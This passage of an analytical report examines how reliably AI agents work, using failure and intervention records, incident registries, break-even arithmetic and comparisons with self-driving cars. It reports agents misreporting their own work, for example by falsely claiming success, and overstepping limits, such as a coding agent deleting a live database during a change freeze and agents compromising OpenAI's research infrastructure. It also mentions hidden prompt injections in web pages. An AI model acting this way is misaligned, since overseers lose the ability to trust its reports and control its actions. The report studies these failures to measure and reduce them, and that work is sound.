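Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, counted breakdowns that became visible when a developer pushed back. A language model identified candidate episodes, and a second pass discarded nearly half of them as unsupported by the conversation. That left 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions between September 2024 and April 2026, or 0.78 per session. Some of the sessions come from an earlier release of SWE-chat. In about 12% of the episodes, the agent misread a request that the developer had left vague, so whether these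 count as agent failures is debatable.

The rate of episodes fell over the period, but a growing share involved the agent breaking an explicit instruction (38% of all episodes) or misreporting its own work (23%), for example by claiming a success it hadn't achieved. False claims of success make failures harder to notice, so some of the fall in the rate could come from failures that developers missed. The count also leaves out cases where developers discarded the agent's work without comment.

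### Records from companies that build or use agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's staff intervened 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. At that pace, interventions per session would fall tenfold in about 19 months. Session length isn't fixed, though, so the decline could partly reflect shorter sessions. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled, as judged by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

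OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge success and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

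That share covers only the successful tasks. If 80% of all such tasks succeeded, fewer than 40% did so without anyone stepping in. If the typical task takes six hours and interventions occur at a constant rate, agents averaged less than nine hours of work between interventions, measured by the time a person would need to do that work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study by outside researchers who had access to the records of an AI customer. It covers 802 developers at that customer, a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. Output meant pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before merging them into the product. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them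 as written by AI.

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. The share that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. If unmerged pull requests count as failures, the failure rate rose by two-thirds, from 9% to 15%. Some of them may be experiments that developers wouldn't have tried when code took longer to write.

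| Record | Exposure | What counts as a failure | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | 229,000 prompts | Interruption or other objection | Stanford researchers | 50% of turns |
| Tang and colleagues | 20,574 sessions | Breakdown visible in developer's pushback | University and Google researchers | 0.78 per session |
| Anthropic | Staff sessions, August to December 2025 | Human intervention | The agent's developer | 5.4 per session, falling to 3.3 |
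| OpenAI | Successful 4-to-8-hour tasks over six months | At least one intervention | The agent's developer | Over half of tasks |
| He and colleagues | 196,212 pull requests | Reverted change | Outside researchers, with company data | Slight decline |

All five records concern programming or AI research. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's commercial service, software engineering made up nearly half and customer service made up no more than a few percent. The sample is large but includes no count of failures, and Anthropic can't reliably link separate tool calls into sessions.

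No comparable public record seems to exist for agents that handle customer service or operate ordinary desktop programs, only individual cases. Pan and colleagues, for example, mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Estimating a failure rate would require knowing how many questions the chatbot answered and how many of those answers were wrong.

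### Better agents, easier tasks or less attentive users

The number of interventions in a record depends on the people as well as the agent:

interventions per task = failures per task × share that users notice + needless interventions per task

If Anthropic's staff never intervened needlessly and noticed 90% of failures in August, that month's 5.4 interventions per session correspond to six failures. The 3.3 interventions per session in December could then mean that failures fell to 3.7 and staff still noticed 90% of them, or that failures stayed at six and staff noticed only 55%. Giving the agent easier tasks would also reduce interventions, even if neither the agent nor its users changed.

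Users often interrupt agents that have not failed. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in at least 19%, the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. These should not be counted as failures, just as Waymo's routine exits from autonomous mode are not counted as disengagements.

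A stricter definition of pushback would help. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, counts a message as pushback in its user study only if the person corrects the agent, stops it before it finishes, or changes course because of what it did. Answering the agent's question doesn't count, and neither does adding information the agent couldn't have had.

#### Evidence on task difficulty

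*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that developers merge agents' pull requests faster, on average, than those written by people. One explanation it offers is that agents' changes are narrower. If developers learn which jobs suit an agent and assign it only those, failures fall even though the agent hasn't improved. This helps the developers, but the drop in failures doesn't show how the agent would do on the jobs they withheld.

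Harder tasks can also hide an improvement, as may have happened when Waymo expanded its tests in San Francisco. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes made up more of the work. Easier tasks therefore probably don't explain why its revert rate stayed steady.

#### Evidence on attention

Limited reviewer attention is a more serious problem in He and colleagues' data. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

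A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem. The revert rate would still have been flat if the share of faulty changes had risen by half while the chance of noticing each fault fell by a third. He and colleagues looked for other signs of trouble and found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code.

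Other studies also find light review of AI-assisted work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that across 224 organisations, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For contributors it calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. AI probably accounts for only part of the gap, because these contributors were already getting less review in early 2024, and their rate fell only to about 40% when the comparison covered the same repositories throughout.

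Acceptance is a poor measure of quality, as Baumann and colleagues' data show. When agents wrote practically all the code in a session, users kept 65% of the agents' code, compared with 56% when people and agents wrote the code together. But code from the first kind of session introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line. Users who accepted more code were apparently checking it less, although the two kinds of session may also involve different projects. The first kind grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over half in recent months.

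Two measures from the same source can move in opposite directions. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier release of SWE-chat in which users pushed back in 41% of turns and 44% of the agents' code survived into the final version. In the September release, users pushed back in 46% of turns and 59% of the code survived. Agents had improved as measured by code survival but become slightly worse as measured by pushback. The group of volunteers had also changed, which could explain either trend.

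Experienced users of Claude Code give it more freedom but also interrupt it more often. Anthropic found that new users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% among people with 750 sessions of experience. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. In either case, the interruption rate can rise this much without the agent getting worse.

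As the number of agents grows, people can no longer watch them all closely. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work. Even if the researchers had done nothing but watch, they could have spent only about 19 minutes on each hour of agent work.

An organisation could tell the three explanations apart by keeping a few extra records. Rerunning a fixed set of old tasks on each new version would show whether the agent had improved. Estimating how long each new task would take a person would show whether the work had become easier. To measure reviewers' attention, the organisation could plant known errors in a small sample of the agent's work and count how many they catch.

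### Repairing an agent

Pan and colleagues recommend that companies manage agents' failures with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), which engineers already use for other machines. It is a version of the test, analyze and fix cycle with different kinds of repair.

The cycle starts with a log of each task, which should record the versions of the model and tools, the amount of use, the information the agent retrieved, the actions it took, the permissions it had, any human interventions, and the effects outside the system. Engineers use the log to find the cause of a failure, which may lie in the model, the program that runs it, the agent's behavior, or how several agents and their supervisors work together. They then make a change and compare the failure rate before and after.

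In July 2025, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Engineers could retrain the model to follow such instructions more reliably, which might prevent many similar failures but would leave some chance of another. They could instead remove the agent's permission to delete live data. If the agent couldn't alter that restriction, it would prevent this particular failure however the model behaved, but it would also block legitimate work that requires deleting live data.

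Some repairs fall between these two. The agent could ask a person to confirm each deletion, or make only deletions that the company can reverse. Confirmation helps only if the person pays attention, so a company that sends its staff hundreds of requests a day may gain little from it. After any repair, engineers should rerun the original case, along with versions that use different wording or tools. A retrained model needs wider retesting than a new permission rule, because retraining can cause regressions.

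### Lists of incidents without exposure

The Replit case comes from *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which contains 487 public reports of failures and security weaknesses from 2022 to 2026. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) caused real harm.

The 24% figure depends mostly on where the reports came from, so it is not a reliable measure of the chance that an agent's failure does harm. Across the whole registry, 179 of the 202 reports of attacks and accidents observed in real use involved harm, compared with five of the 285 reports of researchers' demonstrations and disclosures of weaknesses. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations, the percentage would fall, although agents would be no safer. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most reports raises the figure to 40%.

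The registry also can't show how often agents fail, because it doesn't record how much people used them. Pan and colleagues make this argument about incident lists in general. If the 81 harmful incidents came from 10 million tasks, the rate would be about one in 120,000. If they came from 10 billion, it would be about one in 120 million, which is three nines better. A rising incident count is equally hard to interpret, since use has been rising too. Kumar and colleagues accept this and don't estimate a failure rate or a trend. They recommend using the registry to find cases and check what existing tests omit. For example, it contains 92 accidents in which nobody attacked the agent, while a widely used security test they examined includes only attacks.

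Pan and colleagues propose measuring exposure in task-hours or tool calls. Companies that run agents probably have these totals already, because they charge for use or keep usage logs. They would still need to agree on what counts as a failure and publish the number of failures with the exposure, as California required of companies that tested self-driving cars.

### Evidence that expires

Even a complete record goes out of date when the system changes. Pan and colleagues therefore want engineers to document every change to a prompt, model, tool, permission or workflow and to retest whatever it affects.

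In the study by He and colleagues, the company's logs don't record which model each developer used. Three major models were released between September 2025 and February 2026, and the researchers tried to estimate how each release affected the developers' output. As a check, they tested for the effect of an imaginary release in August 2025 and found an effect just as large, so they couldn't attribute the gains to any particular model.

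Records often lack the details needed to tell whether old evidence still applies. One of Tang and colleagues' two data sources doesn't identify the model. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compares two agent programs on 100 tasks, but its main records don't include the full software versions or model settings, so anyone who repeated the comparison and got a different result would struggle to tell which change had caused it.

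Frequent replacement limits how much reliability a customer can demonstrate. Suppose a company gives its agent 100 tasks a day and its supplier replaces the model every three months. Even if the agent never fails, the company sees only about 9,000 tasks before the model changes. By the rule of three, that is enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 3,000, but only on the model's last day. If the company then has to start counting again, it can never demonstrate a lower rate. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000 within three months, it would need more than 3,300 tasks a day.

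A model's developer could reach that total in hours by pooling records from thousands of customers, but their tools, instructions and permissions differ. Discarding all evidence from the old model is also too strict if the new model behaves much like the old one. Running both on the same tasks would give some idea of how much old evidence to keep, at least for failures common enough to appear in the comparison.

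### What severe failures cost developers

Severe failures are so rare that counts of everyday corrections provide little information about them. Tang and colleagues found that about 90% of breakdowns only wasted developers' effort or reduced their trust, though the model that graded severity agreed with human experts just 64% of the time.

In 2026, agents took unauthorized actions on real systems, including during cybersecurity tests in which developers had reduced the usual safeguards. OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July, it shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release.

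On 7 August, OpenAI added further restrictions to its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing devoted to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by another 59.2%. Researchers moved most of it to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that total computing for this work fell by only about 2%. The restrictions therefore mainly delayed OpenAI's most advanced models and left little computing idle. OpenAI didn't put a price on the delay, so outsiders can't weigh it against the value of the work its agents complete.

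## From driving to language-model agents: forecasts and objections

An agent's mistake can waste a few minutes or halt training for weeks, so the failure rate a user can tolerate depends on the job. To forecast when agents can work unsupervised on a given job, we need to know how reliable they must be and how fast they improve.

### How reliable is reliable enough

Suppose a success is worth G to the user, a failure costs L, and the agent fails with probability p. On average, each unsupervised task is worth

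(1−p)G − pL

which is positive when

p < G/(G+L)

The deployable error rate is the highest error rate at which using an agent doesn't lose money. If each success saves $50 and each mistake costs $5,000, that rate is 50/5,050, or 0.99%, so the agent has to succeed about 99% of the time.

| Cost of a failure, relative to the gain from a success | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
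| 19 times | 95% |
| 99 times | 99% |
| 999 times | 99.9% |

If a failure costs more than four times what a success is worth, an agent's 80% time horizon is not a guide to what it could usefully do alone. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, thinks real tasks often need success rates of 95% or higher, though he says he doesn't know the right figure in general.

L is an average over all failures, so rare disasters can dominate it. If 999 of every 1,000 failures cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million, the average is about $1,100. For a $50 task, that one disaster raises the required success rate from 67% to 96%.

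Most users can also pay someone to check the work. Suppose a check costs C and catches a share d of the failures, and a caught failure costs nothing beyond the check and the lost gain. Each task is then worth

(1−p)G − C − p(1−d)L

Dropping the check saves C but lets through failures that cost pdL on average, so dropping it pays only when p is below C/(dL). In the $50 example, a $10 check that catches 90% of failures makes the agent worth using at any failure rate below 7.3%, and the check is worth its price until the rate drops below 0.22%. At 99% success, the agent loses 50 cents a task without the check and earns $34.50 with it. After first becoming useful, the agent would have to improve by about one and a half nines before its owner had any reason to stop checking.

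People make mistakes too. If a person would fail at the same job 2% of the time, the agent saves $50 in wages, and a failure leaves the user $5,000 worse off than a success, the agent can fail up to 3% of the time and still be the better choice. Ho points out that the professionals METR hired completed one-hour tasks only about half the time. But many of them gave up or lacked the right expertise, so their success rate is probably too low a standard.

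### Why driving suggests a long wait

Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, estimated how reliable people are at dangerous jobs. American drivers kill about one person per 100 million miles. If they make 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in 10 billion is fatal, which is ten nines of reliability. By similar reasoning, airline pilots make a fatal mistake about once in a billion opportunities. The best deep-learning result Vance cited was 99.997%, or about four and a half nines. Vance thought that each further nine typically takes another unit of engineering effort, and Karpathy later said the same of Tesla.

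This comparison exaggerates the gap because it counts every decision a driver makes but only the mistakes that nobody corrected in time. A driver who drifts out of a lane usually steers back, and one reader of the essay recalled that pilots make an error every few minutes but have time to notice it. Other readers attributed some of the reliability to road designers and to decades of improvements in surgical methods. The ten nines therefore measure the reliability of the driver, the car and the road together. Backups, tests and limited permissions would similarly help an agent avoid failures.

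Karpathy expects agents to take about as long as Vance's argument implies. In October 2025 he said the industry was entering the "decade of agents", rather than the year of agents that some companies had claimed. His experience with self-driving cars shaped this view. Carnegie Mellon had a truck driving itself in 1986, 34 years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. He thinks software that many people depend on resembles driving, because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data.

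In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made about a dozen bets, at even odds, that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He gave this a 60% chance. Only Phoenix clearly qualified by the deadline, and he lost money.

Looking back in 2023, he thought 30% to 40% would have been a reasonable estimate and that 10% would have been about as wrong as 60%. He concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and good enough is much bigger than benchmark scores suggest, and he expected the same gap throughout machine learning. He also gave sceptics somewhat more weight. But he rejected the idea that reliability would hold back AI in general. Most minutes of driving are easy, and the job depends on not making a mistake in the rare hard ones, whereas programmers can test their code and think again before anyone uses it.

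His losses are weak evidence for the sceptics. Someone who gave the event a 60% chance of happening gave it a 40% chance of not happening, compared with 90% for a sceptic who gave it a 10% chance, so the outcome favours the sceptic by a factor of 2.25. The other bets add almost no further evidence, because they all depended on roughly the same event.

### Why software may go faster

In METR's 2025 comparison, time horizons for software and mathematics were doubling three to ten times as fast as those for Tesla's driving system. Agents that operate ordinary desktop programs and websites had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, roughly two years behind, but their horizons were growing about as fast. If other kinds of office work follow the same pattern, agents will reach a given time horizon later in that work than in software, but will improve about as quickly.

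However, driving was the only skill in that comparison measured in real use. The others were measured on benchmarks, which METR expects to be easier than real work because they are cheap to run and score. METR didn't know whether agents' performance on real work lags their benchmark performance by a constant factor or improves more slowly. A constant factor would delay agents by a fixed number of doublings. If performance improves more slowly, agents might get better at real work no faster than Tesla's cars do on real roads.

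Unlike a car collision, many digital mistakes can be undone, which lowers L. Suppose a company can reverse 95% of an agent's mistakes for $20 each, and the rest cost $5,000 each. The average failure then costs $269 instead of $5,000, and the success rate needed to break even on a $50 task falls from 99% to 84%.

Agents are also far cheaper to test than cars. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a thousand tasks, a company needs 3,000 runs without a failure, which many copies could finish in an afternoon. The company can usually test an agent's work before it takes effect. An agent can also spend an hour in a data centre on a hard decision, while a car has to decide in a fraction of a second with its onboard computer.

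Finally, a better model improves many kinds of work at once, whereas Waymo extends its service city by city. The published version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Agents that recover from their own errors don't need each step to be as reliable.

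### Where the comparison with driving still holds

These advantages are largest for self-contained tasks that a program can score, and much office work isn't like that. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Ho went through emails he had received and asked why AI hadn't written the replies. The models could produce fluent text, but they had no information about what he had discussed in person or what he wanted. An agent that lacks a fact will usually lack it on every attempt, so voting among copies doesn't help.

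Some digital actions are as irreversible as a car crash. A company can't recall a leaked password or a sent email. Even when a mistake is reversible, someone has to notice it before they can fix it, and by then other people may have built on it.

Agents also face people who try to make them fail. Suppose a malicious instruction hidden in a web page works once in 1,000 attempts. An attacker who tries 1,000 variations has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then use the successful one on every copy of the model, although a single update can also fix every copy. A failure rate measured on ordinary tasks doesn't include this risk. Robotaxis have opponents too, but in 2023 protesters in San Francisco mostly made them stop, by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

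Agents are also harder to train for work that is hard to check. Newsroom America describes how reinforcement learning has driven progress in programming and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer. Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. Human checking of such work also takes more effort and catches fewer errors, so users have less protection at the same failure rate.

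### Success rates on real research work

OpenAI's internal records are the best test so far of whether agents improve as fast at real work as on benchmarks. The company updated them on 18 November 2026, and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the success rates. The horizons in the table come from fitting METR's logistic curve to each month's two success rates, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

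| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon (calculated) | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon (calculated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At OpenAI, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, about the pace of Tesla's system. The two horizons have grown together on METR's benchmark, but apparently not at OpenAI.

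The 80% figures are uncertain because they extend a line through two points to much shorter tasks. The published percentages are rounded, so the actual change could be anything from a fall of a quarter to more than a doubling. But Ramez Naam, who used OpenAI's fuller data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also found that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. He puts the horizon at about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Google's data give about nine minutes. Estimates that convert scores on general capability indices into METR horizons are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than Google's.

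Large differences between kinds of work may explain the slow growth at 80%. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs and 72% of technical questions, but at only 29% of assignments to build environments for training and testing models and 25% of those involving code that runs finished models. If agents master some kinds of work but remain poor at others, their average success rate can double and still be far below 80%, however short the task. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) also notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they now delegate harder ones, the figures understate the improvement.

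OpenAI's researchers value these agents anyway. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. At a 54% failure rate, unsupervised use would be worthwhile only if the loss from a failure were less than 85% of the value of a success, so most of the agents' value probably depends on people checking the results. The median researcher's agent use in October cost about $2,400 a day at list prices. At 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher each day, that is roughly $50 per hour of agent work, which must be subtracted from G.

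### A projection to 99% success

Suppose an agent must complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time. If it has a constant hazard rate, its 80% horizon is

ln(1/0.8) / ln(1/0.99) = 22.2

times its 99% horizon, so it needs an 80% horizon of 22.2 hours. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours in May 2026, by Naam's account. Getting from 4 hours to 22.2 takes log₂ 5.55, or about 2.5, doublings. Under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the hazard falls during the task and the ratio becomes 22.2^(1/0.6), or 175. The agent then needs about 5.5 doublings.

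The table multiplies these by three doubling times. Four months is close to METR's recent estimates, seven months is its original long-run figure, and 20 months is Tesla's pace. The last two columns start from Naam's figure of 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI in October 2026.

| Doubling time | METR's tasks, constant hazard | METR's tasks, Weibull | OpenAI's work, constant hazard | OpenAI's work, Weibull |
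|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10 months | 22 months | 26 months | 37 months |
| 7 months | 17 months | 38 months | 45 months | 66 months |
| 20 months | 49 months | 109 months | 128 months | 187 months |

The shortest entry corresponds to March 2027 and the longest to 2042. METR's logistic curve falls between the other two, at 13, 23 and 67 months for its tasks.

Each additional nine of reliability takes another 13, 23 or 66 months with a constant hazard, depending on the pace of improvement, and 22, 39 or 111 months with the Weibull curve. At the fastest pace and with a constant hazard, an agent that reaches 99% in 10 months would reach 99.9% in just under two years. At Tesla's pace and with the Weibull curve, the same agent would need 18 years.

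METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, reportedly gives a horizon of a working week, which changes the starting point only slightly. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, the usual slope of the logistic curve implies about 8 hours at 80%, or one doubling in the six months since May. With this starting point, the dates for METR's tasks move two months later if the horizon doubles every four months and one month earlier if it doubles every seven. The dates based on Tesla's 20-month doubling time move 14 months earlier, because the horizon has grown much faster than that since May.

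### What the arithmetic leaves out

The projection treats every doubling as equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming this. Tasks of 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so a doubling time estimated from data that include those years may be too short for later progress.

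Fithian's result also makes the 99% horizon harder to interpret. An agent that succeeds on 97% of 30-minute tasks would do only slightly better on 2-minute ones. Splitting its work into 2-minute pieces would therefore bring its success rate on each piece only slightly closer to 99%, and the whole job would succeed only if every piece did.

AI could shorten the doubling time by speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. According to Naam, METR found that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI help probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement because Anthropic redacted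 most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the pace doubled again, a four-month doubling time would become two months, and the first row of the table would read 5, 11, 13 and 19 months. But a capability index doesn't show whether success at the 99% level improves as quickly.

Growth could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that this will happen in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. In November, METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still a tenfold rise per year, so there was no clear sign of a slowdown yet.

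The projection leaves out ways a user can get to 99% without a better model. A company can choose the tasks its agent does well, reject bad results with automatic tests, and use voting to remove random errors. For monitoring training runs, where OpenAI's agents already succeed 79% of the time, these methods might be enough to reach 99% within months. They would help less with work that nobody knows how to test.

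### How forecasters treat reliability

Most of the prominent forecasts from 2026 concern the automation of AI research, and they track capability at 50% or 80% success. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a typical example from early in the year, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour 50% horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and the working-week horizon reported in November is near the top of the forecast's range. The forecast was too cautious, but it only concerned success half the time.

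The AI Futures Project's original *AI 2027* scenario went further. In it, by late 2026 models complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 they complete tasks that take more than a year. Naam calculates that this overstates the 80% horizon on real work by more than a hundredfold. *AI 2027* had expected some gap between benchmark and real tasks, and Naam notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. Those would take a little over two years at four months each, or 11 years at Tesla's pace. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would lengthen the delay.

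METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to shorten their timelines. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, saying an intelligence explosion now seems likely in 2027. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones calls the most alarming near-term predictions outliers, even among people who worry about such risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

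These forecasters have some reason to give the 99% horizon little weight. A failed experiment mostly wastes computing time, so L is small, and researchers can discard a bad result and try again. An agent that succeeds half the time may therefore speed up research a great deal long before anyone would trust it to run a payroll. But L is small only for ordinary mistakes, not when an agent attacks other systems or tampers with the models it helps to build.

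Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, has changed his view the most. In 2023 he gave about a 30% chance that transformative AI would arrive by July 2033, defining it as systems as economically important as cheap simulations of human experts. In November 2026, speaking for himself, he saw a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

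The danger he describes is an AI system that deliberately acts against people, which a failure rate on office tasks doesn't measure. This danger would also lower the failure rate required for deployment. If a $50 task carried some chance of a trillion-dollar loss, the deployable rate for that failure would be one in 20 billion, slightly stricter than the one in 10 billion that Vance estimated for human drivers. By the rule of three, showing that an agent met this rate would take 60 billion tasks without such a failure.
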